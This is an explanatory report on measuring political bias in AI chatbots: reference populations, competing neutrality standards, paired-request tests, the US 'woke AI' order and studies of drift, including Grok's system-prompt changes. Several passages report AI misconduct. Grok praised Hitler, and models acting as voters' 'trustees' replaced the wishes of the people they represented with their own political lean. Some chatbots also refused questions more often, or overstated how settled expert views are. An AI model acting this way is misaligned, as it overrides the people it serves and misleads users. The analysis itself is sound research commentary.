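When researchers have no survey of voters on the same questions, they often compare models with politicians or parties, as in the Swiss and Swedish studies. Parliaments can differ greatly from the electorate because of how countries turn votes into seats. In Britain's 2024 general election, for example, the anti-immigration party Reform UK won about 14 percent of the vote but only 5 of the 650 seats. Comparing a model with members of Parliament would have given Reform's voters almost no weight. Legislators may also vote with their party against their own views.

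A party's programme usually has one position on each issue, while its voters have many, and some vote for the party despite disagreeing with it. Suppose a party's programme is at −2 on nuclear power, but its voters average −0.8. A model at −1 would be well to the right of the programme and slightly to the left of the voters' average.

### Which questions represent politics

Every survey of political views covers some issues and leaves out others. Suppose a model is 0.5 to the left of the public on each social question and 0.3 to its right on each economic question. With twelve social questions and five economic ones, the average gap is

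(12 × (−0.5) + 5 × 0.3)/17 = −0.26

so the model looks left-wing. Giving the two subjects equal weight reduces the gap to −0.10. If voters care much more about the economy and it gets 80 percent of the weight, the gap becomes +0.14 and the model looks right-wing. Its answers are the same in all three calculations.

How researchers classify an issue can also change the result a lot. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, recorded which issues appeared when they searched for information about the 2024 US election. In Google's results, 83 percent of the issues mattered more to Republican voters. The figure fell to 62 percent when the researchers left out the economy, which both parties' voters considered important.

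No list of issues is neutral. Researchers can choose questions that voters call important, questions that divide the parties, or questions that parliament will soon vote on. Reporting the gap for each issue lets readers see how much the overall result depends on that choice.

### Surveys older or newer than the model

The American and Brazilian comparisons rely largely on surveys from 2022, but the models are several years newer. If public opinion has shifted since then, the measured gap includes that shift as well as the difference between the model and today's public.

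Party positions can move quickly, as Pew's figures on AI regulation show. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent. Among Democrats it rose by 20 points, to 74 percent. The national share rose only from 62 to 67 percent. A chatbot that expressed little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI in both years would have sounded more like a Republican in 2024 and more like a Democrat in 2026.

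A survey newer than the model's training data avoids the risk that the model has learned the published results. That risk is greatest when the model predicts public opinion, but learned results could also affect the model's own answers. However, people answering a newer survey may have reacted to events that are missing from the training data. Web search can supply the news, but the model's answers then also depend on which pages the search returns. The cleanest comparison would ask people and models the same questions in the same week and give both the same background information.

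### How often should chatbots mention Nigel Farage?

A chatbot can also give a party an advantage by mentioning it too often, and judging how often is too often requires a reference point. In May 2026, Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, a firm that analyses AI search results, said that Nigel Farage's Reform UK was appearing "significantly more than you would expect". Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian story, says Peec ran 5,000 prompts about British politics repeatedly over several weeks. Farage came up more often than the prime minister, Keir Starmer, across several AI systems.

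The story does not report what Landwehr expected. If Reform received 25 percent of all party mentions, an invented figure, that would be well above its 14 percent of the vote in 2024 and far above its share of seats in Parliament. But it would be slightly below the roughly 28 percent of English council seats it won in May 2026, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Polls taken while the prompts were running would better measure the party's support at the time, and its share of news coverage would show whether chatbots were just repeating what journalists wrote about.

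The published percentages can't be compared with any of these benchmarks, because they count mentions and one answer can mention every party. Reform appeared in 88 percent of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but if every summary mentioned every party, each party would score 100 percent. The story also reports that Starmer appeared in 11 percent of ChatGPT's answers, but that figure is for a person rather than a party, and for a different product.

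The choice of prompts could explain part of the result. One was about which political leaders were "strongest on immigration policy", a subject closely associated with Farage. Reform was more visible in answers about immigration and council tax, and Labour in answers about the National Health Service, so a different mix of subjects would have changed the totals.

Peec also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its business depends on organisations caring about their visibility in AI answers. It has not published its full method, so outsiders can't check the counts. Landwehr suggested that Reform's habit of posting the same messages in many social media comments had helped it, and Facebook was the source the AI systems cited most. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a party that is rising in the polls would probably get more mentions anyway.

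### A study that states its benchmarks

Damião and colleagues also measured how often parties appeared, but specified what they compared the results with. In the week before the June 2024 European Parliament election, they put neutral questions to four search engines, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They sorted the politicians and parties in the results into five groups, from the radical left to the radical right. For Google and ChatGPT, they compared each group's share of mentions with its result in the 2019 election, its standing in current polls and its share of news coverage.

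The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points higher than its 2019 results would predict, 30 points higher than polls would and 17 points higher than news coverage would. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than past results or polls would predict, but not more than news coverage would. Damião and colleagues conclude that media attention can't fully explain the radical right's prominence in either Google or ChatGPT, but their comparison supports this only for Google.

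None of the three benchmarks is neutral. Past election results make any party that has grown since the last election look overrepresented. Polls reflect current support, but a chatbot that mentioned parties strictly in proportion to it would hardly ever mention a new one. News coverage reflects editors' choices, so if newspapers write too much about one party, a chatbot that copies them will look balanced. Damião and colleagues also tested a fourth standard, equal attention for every group, which would give a tiny movement as much space as a governing party. A result that holds under all four standards, as Google's did, is much stronger than one that depends on which standard is chosen.

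The findings for chatbots are less certain than those for search engines because they come from only about 200 answers, and the models date from 2024. ChatGPT also mentioned the Greens more than most of the benchmarks would predict, so it did not favour only the right. The researchers did not record whether the mentions were positive or negative. A chatbot could name radical-right parties more often than any others while criticising them every time, so these results don't contradict the questionnaires that place ChatGPT on the left.

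## What would count as a neutral answer?

Researchers who agree on a population may still disagree about which answer is neutral, so the same answer can pass one test of neutrality and fail another. Some use the middle of the answer scale, some the public's median, and some a point between the main parties. Others check whether an answer covers several views, or whether a chatbot treats requests from the left and the right alike, without defining a neutral position.

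### Three centres for one question

Suppose a survey in an invented country asks what share of childcare costs the government should pay. Paying more is the left-wing position.

| Government's share | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support | 10% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 20% |

The left-wing party promises to pay 100 percent and the right-wing party 50 percent. A chatbot answers "50 percent".

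| Standard | Neutral answer | Where the chatbot stands |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 50% | Neutral |
| Public's median | 25% | To the left |
| Midway between the parties | 75% | To the right |

The midpoint requires no polling and stays the same from country to country, which makes it convenient for comparing chatbots. But it depends on which options the survey offers. If the survey had left out "100 percent", the scale would run from 75 to 0, its midpoint would be 37.5, and the chatbot would be to the left of it.

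The public's median view is the best standard for claims about chatbots and public opinion because it depends on what people think, though researchers must first settle whose median to use. It is a flawed standard for good answers, because the majority can be wrong. Most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage in the 1960s, and a chatbot that matched the median then would have disapproved too.

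A point midway between the parties reflects the choice that voters face, but a party can move this point by changing its own policy. If the right-wing party decided that the government should pay nothing, the midway point would fall from 75 to 50 percent, and the chatbot would count as neutral without changing its answer. This standard therefore rewards a party for becoming more extreme. In a country with eight parties, somebody also has to decide which ones to include.

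Media researchers faced the same choice long before chatbots existed. In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo counted how often American news outlets and members of Congress cited various think tanks. An outlet that cited the same mix as a liberal senator got a similar score. Groseclose and Milyo treated the average member of Congress as the neutral point, and nearly all the outlets were to the left of it.

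Critics replied that a reporter may cite a think tank because its staff know the subject, while a politician cites it for support. The method also put the American Civil Liberties Union near the centre, partly because Republicans had quoted its objections to a campaign-finance law. Choosing a different neutral point would not have solved either problem. The same objection applies to judging a chatbot's politics by the sources it cites.

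### Covering several views, or declining to choose

A chatbot could also describe the disagreement instead of taking a position. If it covered views in proportion to their support, it would spend about a third of its childcare answer on the 25 percent subsidy and a tenth on free childcare. Users would learn what other people think, and the views of small groups would get some space. But popularity is a poor guide to the quality of an argument, and a new idea, like a new party, would get almost no space.

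American broadcasting had a looser rule of this kind from 1949 to 1987. *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, describes how the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that stations avoided controversial subjects rather than give time to every side. A chatbot developer facing penalties for unbalanced answers might likewise make its chatbot avoid those subjects.

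There is a good argument for declining to take a side when the question is about values. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has no special authority on abortion, and those users can make up their own minds. The policy works badly when one answer is clearly right. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer.

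Declining to take a position can also favour one side. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Hall says that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo. If a user asks whether to support a reform and the chatbot only lists considerations on both sides, the user may be more likely to leave things as they are, which helps whichever side wants less change.

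### Equal treatment of opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a chatbot helps both sides equally, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach a topic from opposite political sides. For example, one might be about Democratic healthcare policies and the other about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

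Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent), Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94) did about equally well. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison doesn't exactly match what users see.

This standard is attractive because nobody has to locate the centre. A chatbot that writes a persuasive essay for one party but refuses to write one for the other is treating them unequally, wherever the centre is. But equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. If a vaccine is safe, a chatbot should give stronger evidence when asked to show that it is safe than when asked to show that it is dangerous.

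An even-handed chatbot can also write one-sided answers. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Two one-sided essays of equal quality pass Anthropic's main test, but the Washington Post would have scored each as one-sided.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter version of the same idea. They asked models to praise and criticise paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 then checked each pair of responses for 38 techniques of subtle persuasion, such as adding caveats to only one response. In one example, GPT-5.5 itself wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam".

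On this test, where 100 percent would mean no detected difference in tone or framing, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5, GPT-5.5 38.0 and Grok 4.3 25.2. These models are newer than the ones Anthropic tested, and the requests were different, but much of the drop probably comes from the stricter definition of "equal". Anthropic had warned that the more aspects of an answer a test compares, the less likely a model is to count as even-handed.

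The pairs are open to dispute. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as the left-wing counterpart of Christianity, which reflects American party politics more than the views of Muslims, many of whom are socially conservative. A model's criticisms of Obama and Reagan might also differ because the two presidents did different things in office.

A chatbot could get a good score for tone by hedging every answer, so Phan and colleagues added a second score for helpfulness. They call it "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average of separate ratings, so a middling score doesn't show whether the model helped both sides equally. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50 percent, the same as a model that gave both sides half the help they asked for. Only a score near 100 percent shows that both sides got good answers.

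### Five kinds of biased behaviour

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, defines bias by how a chatbot behaves. It lists five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for one side
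- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

By this definition, a chatbot that said "I think the government should pay 25 percent" would be biased even though it agreed with the median citizen. A chatbot that refused to discuss childcare would also be biased. The fourth fault does not specify which views are legitimate, and on a subject such as immigration, that can be most of what people disagree about.

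OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour scored above zero. Either its staff could not write a fully neutral answer, or GPT-5 gave neutral answers scores above zero.

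Charged liberal questions increased the bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. That comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally provocative. One liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded". To judge whether they are equally far from neutral, we need a neutral point for questions as well as answers.

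OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the political ones. If 1 percent of responses were political, up to 1 percent of those could show signs of bias.

Neither company compared its chatbot's answers with the opinions of any population. A chatbot could pass both tests and still be to the left or right of the public when it takes a position.

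### Who should judge the answers

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked Claude's judgments of even-handedness against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar test with human graders. This shows the grading is consistent, but two models with the same political blind spot would also agree.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a blind spot. The models it tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. If a company trained a chatbot until a model like these rated its answers neutral, the answers might end up to the right of centre.

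Hall argues that ordinary readers, not the companies themselves, should decide what looks slanted. He tested this approach with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer, also of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. The study's neutral point is where readers, on average, see no slant either way.

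On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by xAI's. Google's seemed the least slanted, with about a quarter of the slant readers saw in OpenAI's. When the researchers repeated the exercise with five major models in late summer 2025, Grok seemed the furthest left, and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five.

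Partisans are biased judges, however. In a 1985 experiment, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Suppose Republicans rate a balanced answer at −0.6 (left) and Democrats rate it at +0.3 (right). With equal numbers of each party, the average is −0.15, and the answer looks left-wing only because Republicans are more suspicious.

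The hostile media effect can't explain the study's main result, though. If Democrats were seeing fair answers as hostile, they would have perceived a slant to the right, but they too saw most companies' models as leaning left. That makes their ratings more convincing evidence than the Republicans'. The size of the average slant is less certain, because the effect could still have exaggerated the Republicans' ratings.

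Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. When asked about the death penalty, one of Google's models acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side.

The study mostly used questions about values, which have no factually correct answer. On a question of fact, the true answer can look slanted, and a company that aimed for zero perceived slant would have a reason to soften it. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh readers' perceptions. Surveys this large are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and in 2025 AI predictions of readers' ratings were not accurate enough to replace them.

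### The US government's definition

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

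The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. It says DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and all its examples of biased models are about race or gender. Because it gives no example of a right-wing dogma, its definition of neutrality offers little help in recognising bias toward the right.

The order also leaves unclear whether a lean is acceptable if the developer discloses it. It calls for neutral tools, but bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments only if these are not "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". It also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read this way, the rule is mainly about hidden intentions, so it might allow a left lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text but would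 forbid even a small one that was deliberate and undisclosed.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the definition of neutrality but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must require a vendor to provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. The memo includes no passing score or reference population. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

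Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. With no required test, a company could choose the definition of neutrality on which its model does best. Meta, for example, could look for a different test instead of submitting Llama 4's 66 percent, which would be a poor result.

The privacy group EPIC and its partners objected to a draft contract rule that would have let the government judge models by its own benchmarks. They argued that because "ideological neutrality" is undefined, an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics.

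In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause that named DEI as a dogma. The June revision dropped that reference and made vendors liable for the cost of removing a model only if they had failed to fix a problem after written notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency issued its AI contract rules in October, ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The rules took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

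The budget office's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying AI later in October to support the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). None of these rules requires consumer chatbots to be neutral, and the executive order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private-sector models work.

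### When the public disagrees with the evidence

The two principles in the order can conflict. Suppose 60 percent of the public believes that a tariff on imported steel makes cars cheaper. Cars contain steel, so the tariff tends to make them more expensive, and a chatbot that repeated the median view would be wrong. Whether the country should have the tariff anyway, to protect steelworkers' jobs, is a different question. Economists can estimate how many jobs it would save and what it would cost, but not how much those jobs are worth to voters.

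Expert consensus is therefore a good standard for the first question and a poor one for the second. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested how closely 15 models match expert consensus in economics, using 885 propositions that a panel of leading economists had already judged on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Gemini 3.0 Flash chose the panel's most common answer most often, 64.6 percent of the time, and Grok 4.1 chose it least often, 45.2 percent of the time. Individual economists chose it 52.4 percent of the time on average, and 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than that.

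The models' answers were further from the economists' most common answer when the economists disagreed with one another. Gürdal and Torul treat this as a failure, but if only 40 percent of a panel supports the most common answer, a model that gives a different one isn't necessarily wrong. In such cases, a model should report the disagreement. The models instead made economics look more settled than it is. They chose "uncertain" in only 12.5 percent of their answers, compared with 21.0 percent for the economists, and reported an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

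Experts also have political views. On the same questions, 13 of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour government intervention. In the American voter survey, almost every model was to the left of the median voter on healthcare and government spending. The two results are compatible because the comparison groups and most of the questions differed. But someone who treated the more interventionist economists as neutral would conclude that the models lean right.

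Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, examined what happens when a model puts people's interests ahead of their opinions. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents wish, from a trustee, who votes for what seems best for them. The researchers had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic act in both roles for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be with and without the policy, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. In one version of the test, the total for each option was

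U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the estimate for the first period and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

Suppose a policy would give someone 40 points in the first period and 60 in each later one, while rejecting it would give them 50 in every period. With α at 0.2, the totals are about 55 for the policy and 62 for rejecting it, so the trustee votes no. With α at 1, the totals are 340 and 300, so the trustee votes yes.

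When the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent in the delegate role to nearly 100 percent. Scientists broadly agree on the need to cut emissions, so this looks like an improvement. But support for more immigration, which the study treated as contested, also rose, from 59 to 92 percent. Both changes brought the votes closer to the models' default answers. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched those defaults 19 percent of the time in the delegate role and 62 percent in the trustee role. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92 to 86 percent.

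The voters were invented, and nobody checked whether real people would have voted as the delegate predicted. The trustee also didn't always follow the experts. Economists oppose higher tariffs, but GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them fell from 64 to 3 percent. The experiment still shows that "follow the evidence" is a risky instruction when the evidence doesn't settle the question, because a model may treat its own political lean as expertise.

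Hall proposes that chatbots state settled facts plainly and set out the trade-offs on questions of value. People also disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values. The executive order lists systemic racism among ideological concepts, while many social scientists study it as an empirical question.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that true political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. They said that neutrality is itself subjective and that there is bias in training data and in how people use chatbots. They also drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

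The childcare question supports the first half of this argument in a limited sense. The three standards require different answers (25, 50 and 75 percent), so no single figure can satisfy them all. A chatbot could avoid naming a figure, but it would still have to choose which options to mention, in what order and at what length. It can still meet an individual standard, since an answer of "25 percent" matches the public's median exactly.

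Aldahoul and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that political bias isn't well defined. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would have to be a distance from neutrality, they argue, and nobody has a clear definition of neutrality. They prefer to describe a model's ideology, meaning the pattern of positions it expresses.

If they are right, approximation has a problem too, because nobody can tell whether an answer is getting closer to an undefined point. In the childcare example, though, this is a problem only for some answers. A chatbot that moves from 0 to 25 percent gets closer to all three neutral points. One at 100 percent is to the left of all of them, so it is reasonable to call it biased to the left. The objection holds between 25 and 75 percent, where any move toward one neutral point is a move away from another.

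Developers can also reduce unequal treatment without agreeing on where the centre is. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to respond consistently to paired requests. Its score for consistent tone and framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. One AI model judged the answers during training and another scored the final results, so the improvement doesn't depend on how a single model judges. But it counts as an improvement only if one accepts the pairs as fair, and no human ratings confirmed that readers would find the new answers more neutral.

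A claim that a chatbot leans left or right is therefore most reliable when several standards agree, as the American voter survey and the readers' ratings do about OpenAI's models.

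## Have chatbots' answers moved to the right over time?

Researchers measure drift by comparing a chatbot's answers with its earlier ones, so they don't need to agree on a neutral point or a reference population. Grok's answers moved right in the summer of 2025, and changes to its instructions were enough to cause the shift. Some studies of the other major chatbots find a small move to the right, and one finds none.

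### The "Turning right?" study

Many of the headlines about a rightward shift come from *"Turning right?"*, a 2025 paper by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu in the journal Humanities and Social Sciences Communications. They gave the Political Compass Test to several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. As Hedrih reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025), they collected 3,000 responses from each model through three accounts, with default settings, and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. Newer versions scored further right on both economic and social issues, but all stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart.

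The versions were already old when the paper appeared. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* names GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 as an earlier version and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106 as newer ones. The last four digits give the month and day of release, and these versions date from June and November 2023. OpenAI released them a year before the 2024 election, which rules out linking the shift between them to the technology industry's embrace of Donald Trump. News of the study broke in February 2025, just after Trump returned to office, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* mentions the temptation to make that link.

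With 3,000 responses per model, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. If a model's score had a standard deviation of 1 point across runs on the test's 20-point scale, a difference of about 0.05 points between two versions, or 0.25% of the scale, would be significant. ZME Science calls the actual shift marginal.

Comparing only a few versions of a chatbot can't establish a trend, however many responses researchers collect from each. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the average of two scores for equal treatment of left and right was 40.8 percent for GPT-4, 64.7 for GPT-5, 43.0 for GPT-5.2 and 57.2 for GPT-5.5. Someone who tested only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would report a steep decline, while someone who tested only GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 would report an improvement. These scores don't measure left-right position, but positions could also move back and forth between versions.

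The test could also have produced some of the shift, because a new version of a chatbot would seem to have moved right if it simply agreed with more of the propositions.

### What could have caused the shift

Liu and colleagues suggest several causes, including new training data, changes to OpenAI's filters for political topics, unintended side effects of training, and the influence of users. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data or how it sets the filters, so outsiders can't check the first two. Hedrih quotes the paper's claim that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets", but this would be hard to establish without access to those datasets.

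The argument that users influenced the shift is that GPT-3.5, which had more users, moved further right than GPT-4. Two models are too few to support this, especially since they differed in many other ways. The paper also describes ChatGPT as a system that continually learns from user feedback, according to Desmarais. But the weights of a dated version are fixed at release, so it doesn't keep learning from users. Users could have influenced the shift only if OpenAI used their conversations or ratings to train the next version.

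A simpler explanation is that developers changed the fine-tuning. They often do this between versions, and Rozado's experiment with left-leaning and right-leaning text showed that fine-tuning can move a model in either direction. The study can't confirm this explanation either, because its data include only the models' answers.

### Replaying Grok's old instructions

The New York Times tested one cause directly. For its September 2025 article *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, the reporters ran the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They could do this because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, as the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact notes, and because Grok's API, a connection for software developers,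 let them supply their own prompt.

The Decoder and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describe the main changes in 2025:

| Date | Instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | An earlier prompt | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | Be "politically incorrect" | Grok said the left had been linked to more violent incidents |
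| After Grok praised Hitler in early July | xAI withdrew that instruction | Answers moved clearly to the left |
| July 11 | Be more independent and don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Answers moved right again |
| July 15 | xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | |

By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right and about a third had moved left, according to the newspaper as quoted by FlowingData. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left. These counts don't show how far each answer moved, so they can't be turned into an average shift. If the 14 leftward moves were large and the 21 rightward ones small, Grok's average could have moved left.

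The dates of the tests matter as much as the counts. Someone who tested Grok just before and just after xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction would have reported a sharp move to the left, while someone who started testing a few days later would have reported a sharp move to the right.

The reporters replayed old prompts with the same questions and the same underlying model, so if the answers change by more than they normally vary, the instructions must be responsible. But this method doesn't reproduce what people saw in May. xAI launched Grok 4 right after the Hitler posts, as Metaxa and Engler mention, so Grok's users got a new model as well as new instructions. The invented positions below, on the scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), show why this matters.

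| | May instructions | July instructions |
|---|---|---|
| May model | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| July model | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Users would have seen the answers move from −1.0 to −0.1, a shift of 0.9. Running both sets of instructions on the July model would produce a shift of 0.7, but running them on the May model would produce only 0.4, perhaps because the newer model follows instructions more closely. A full account would require testing both models with both sets of instructions, but developers often withdraw old models before anyone has done this.

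A replay can also miss instructions that a company hasn't published. In October 2026, researchers noticed extra, hidden instructions in some requests to Grok, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

### Grok after the summer of 2025

In autumn 2025, Brookings gave Grok the Political Compass Test with the same wording as Rozado's 2024 study and found that Grok's answers had moved clearly to the right since that study. But when Brookings gave Grok a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types, the result was "establishment liberal", a group on the left.

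There is better evidence that the instructions in Grok's system prompt caused the shift than that fine-tuning did, although Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause. Many answers moved in the Times replay without any retraining, and the business version of Grok, which lacked the editorial instructions, was more neutral. Brookings' main example is a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok first answered "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to fix this by the next morning, and the new answer was low fertility. xAI could have made that change overnight by editing the system prompt. Fine-tuning may also have contributed to the shift.

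It is hard to tell how Grok's position changed later because each study used a different test. In the Washington Post test of June 2026, Grok 4.3 still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. In October 2026, the research firm Convovo asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and 92 percent of its answers named the Republican. Sizov explains in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026) that Convovo used the API and told the model to name one candidate without hedging, whereas the consumer apps declined to choose. Because the tests differed and nobody put Convovo's questions to Grok 4.3, the two results don't show that Grok moved far to the right between June and October.

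The Convovo study also suggests that Grok's choices depended heavily on what it found online. Begeek reports that Grok refused to pick a candidate in 27 of 30 cases without web access. New search results alone could therefore change its answers over time.

Grok's answers also vary a lot, which makes a real shift harder to detect. *PoliticsBench* scored it in 20 role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Its average was −7.8, and its standard deviation was 30.8, nearly four times that of most other models. If another version's scores varied as much, and independently, the two averages would have to be about 20 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

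### Small shifts in other chatbots

Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in the other mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), despite the Trump administration's pressure on AI companies, including the July 2025 executive order on "woke" AI. But it could not fully compare two of the four over time, because Gemini refused to answer throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

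The Brookings test could also have missed a small shift. Brookings asked each question three times and used the most common answer. Metaxa and Engler estimate that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 repetitions. Gab's Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the Brookings questions, although the mainstream chatbots may be more consistent.

*Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions were based on real changes in regulation. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the shift grew over time. It varied in size by topic and model, and often coincided with the release of a new version. These results are compatible with those from Brookings, since weekly measurements can reveal a shift too small for a quiz repeated three times to detect.

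The models also hedged more over time, which could explain some of the drift. Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's answers are left-leaning, scored −1, and the rest are neutral, scored 0. Its average is −0.6. If the chatbot hedges more and the share of left-leaning answers falls to 40 percent, the average moves right to −0.4, even though none of the answers are right-leaning. To distinguish this from an increase in right-leaning answers, a study needs to report the shares of left, neutral and right answers as well as the average.

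*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have also become less left-leaning. It compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using 4,000 answers to political and personality questionnaires. The newer models still had progressive personality profiles. The study covers a much longer period than "Turning right?", but includes only four models from one company.

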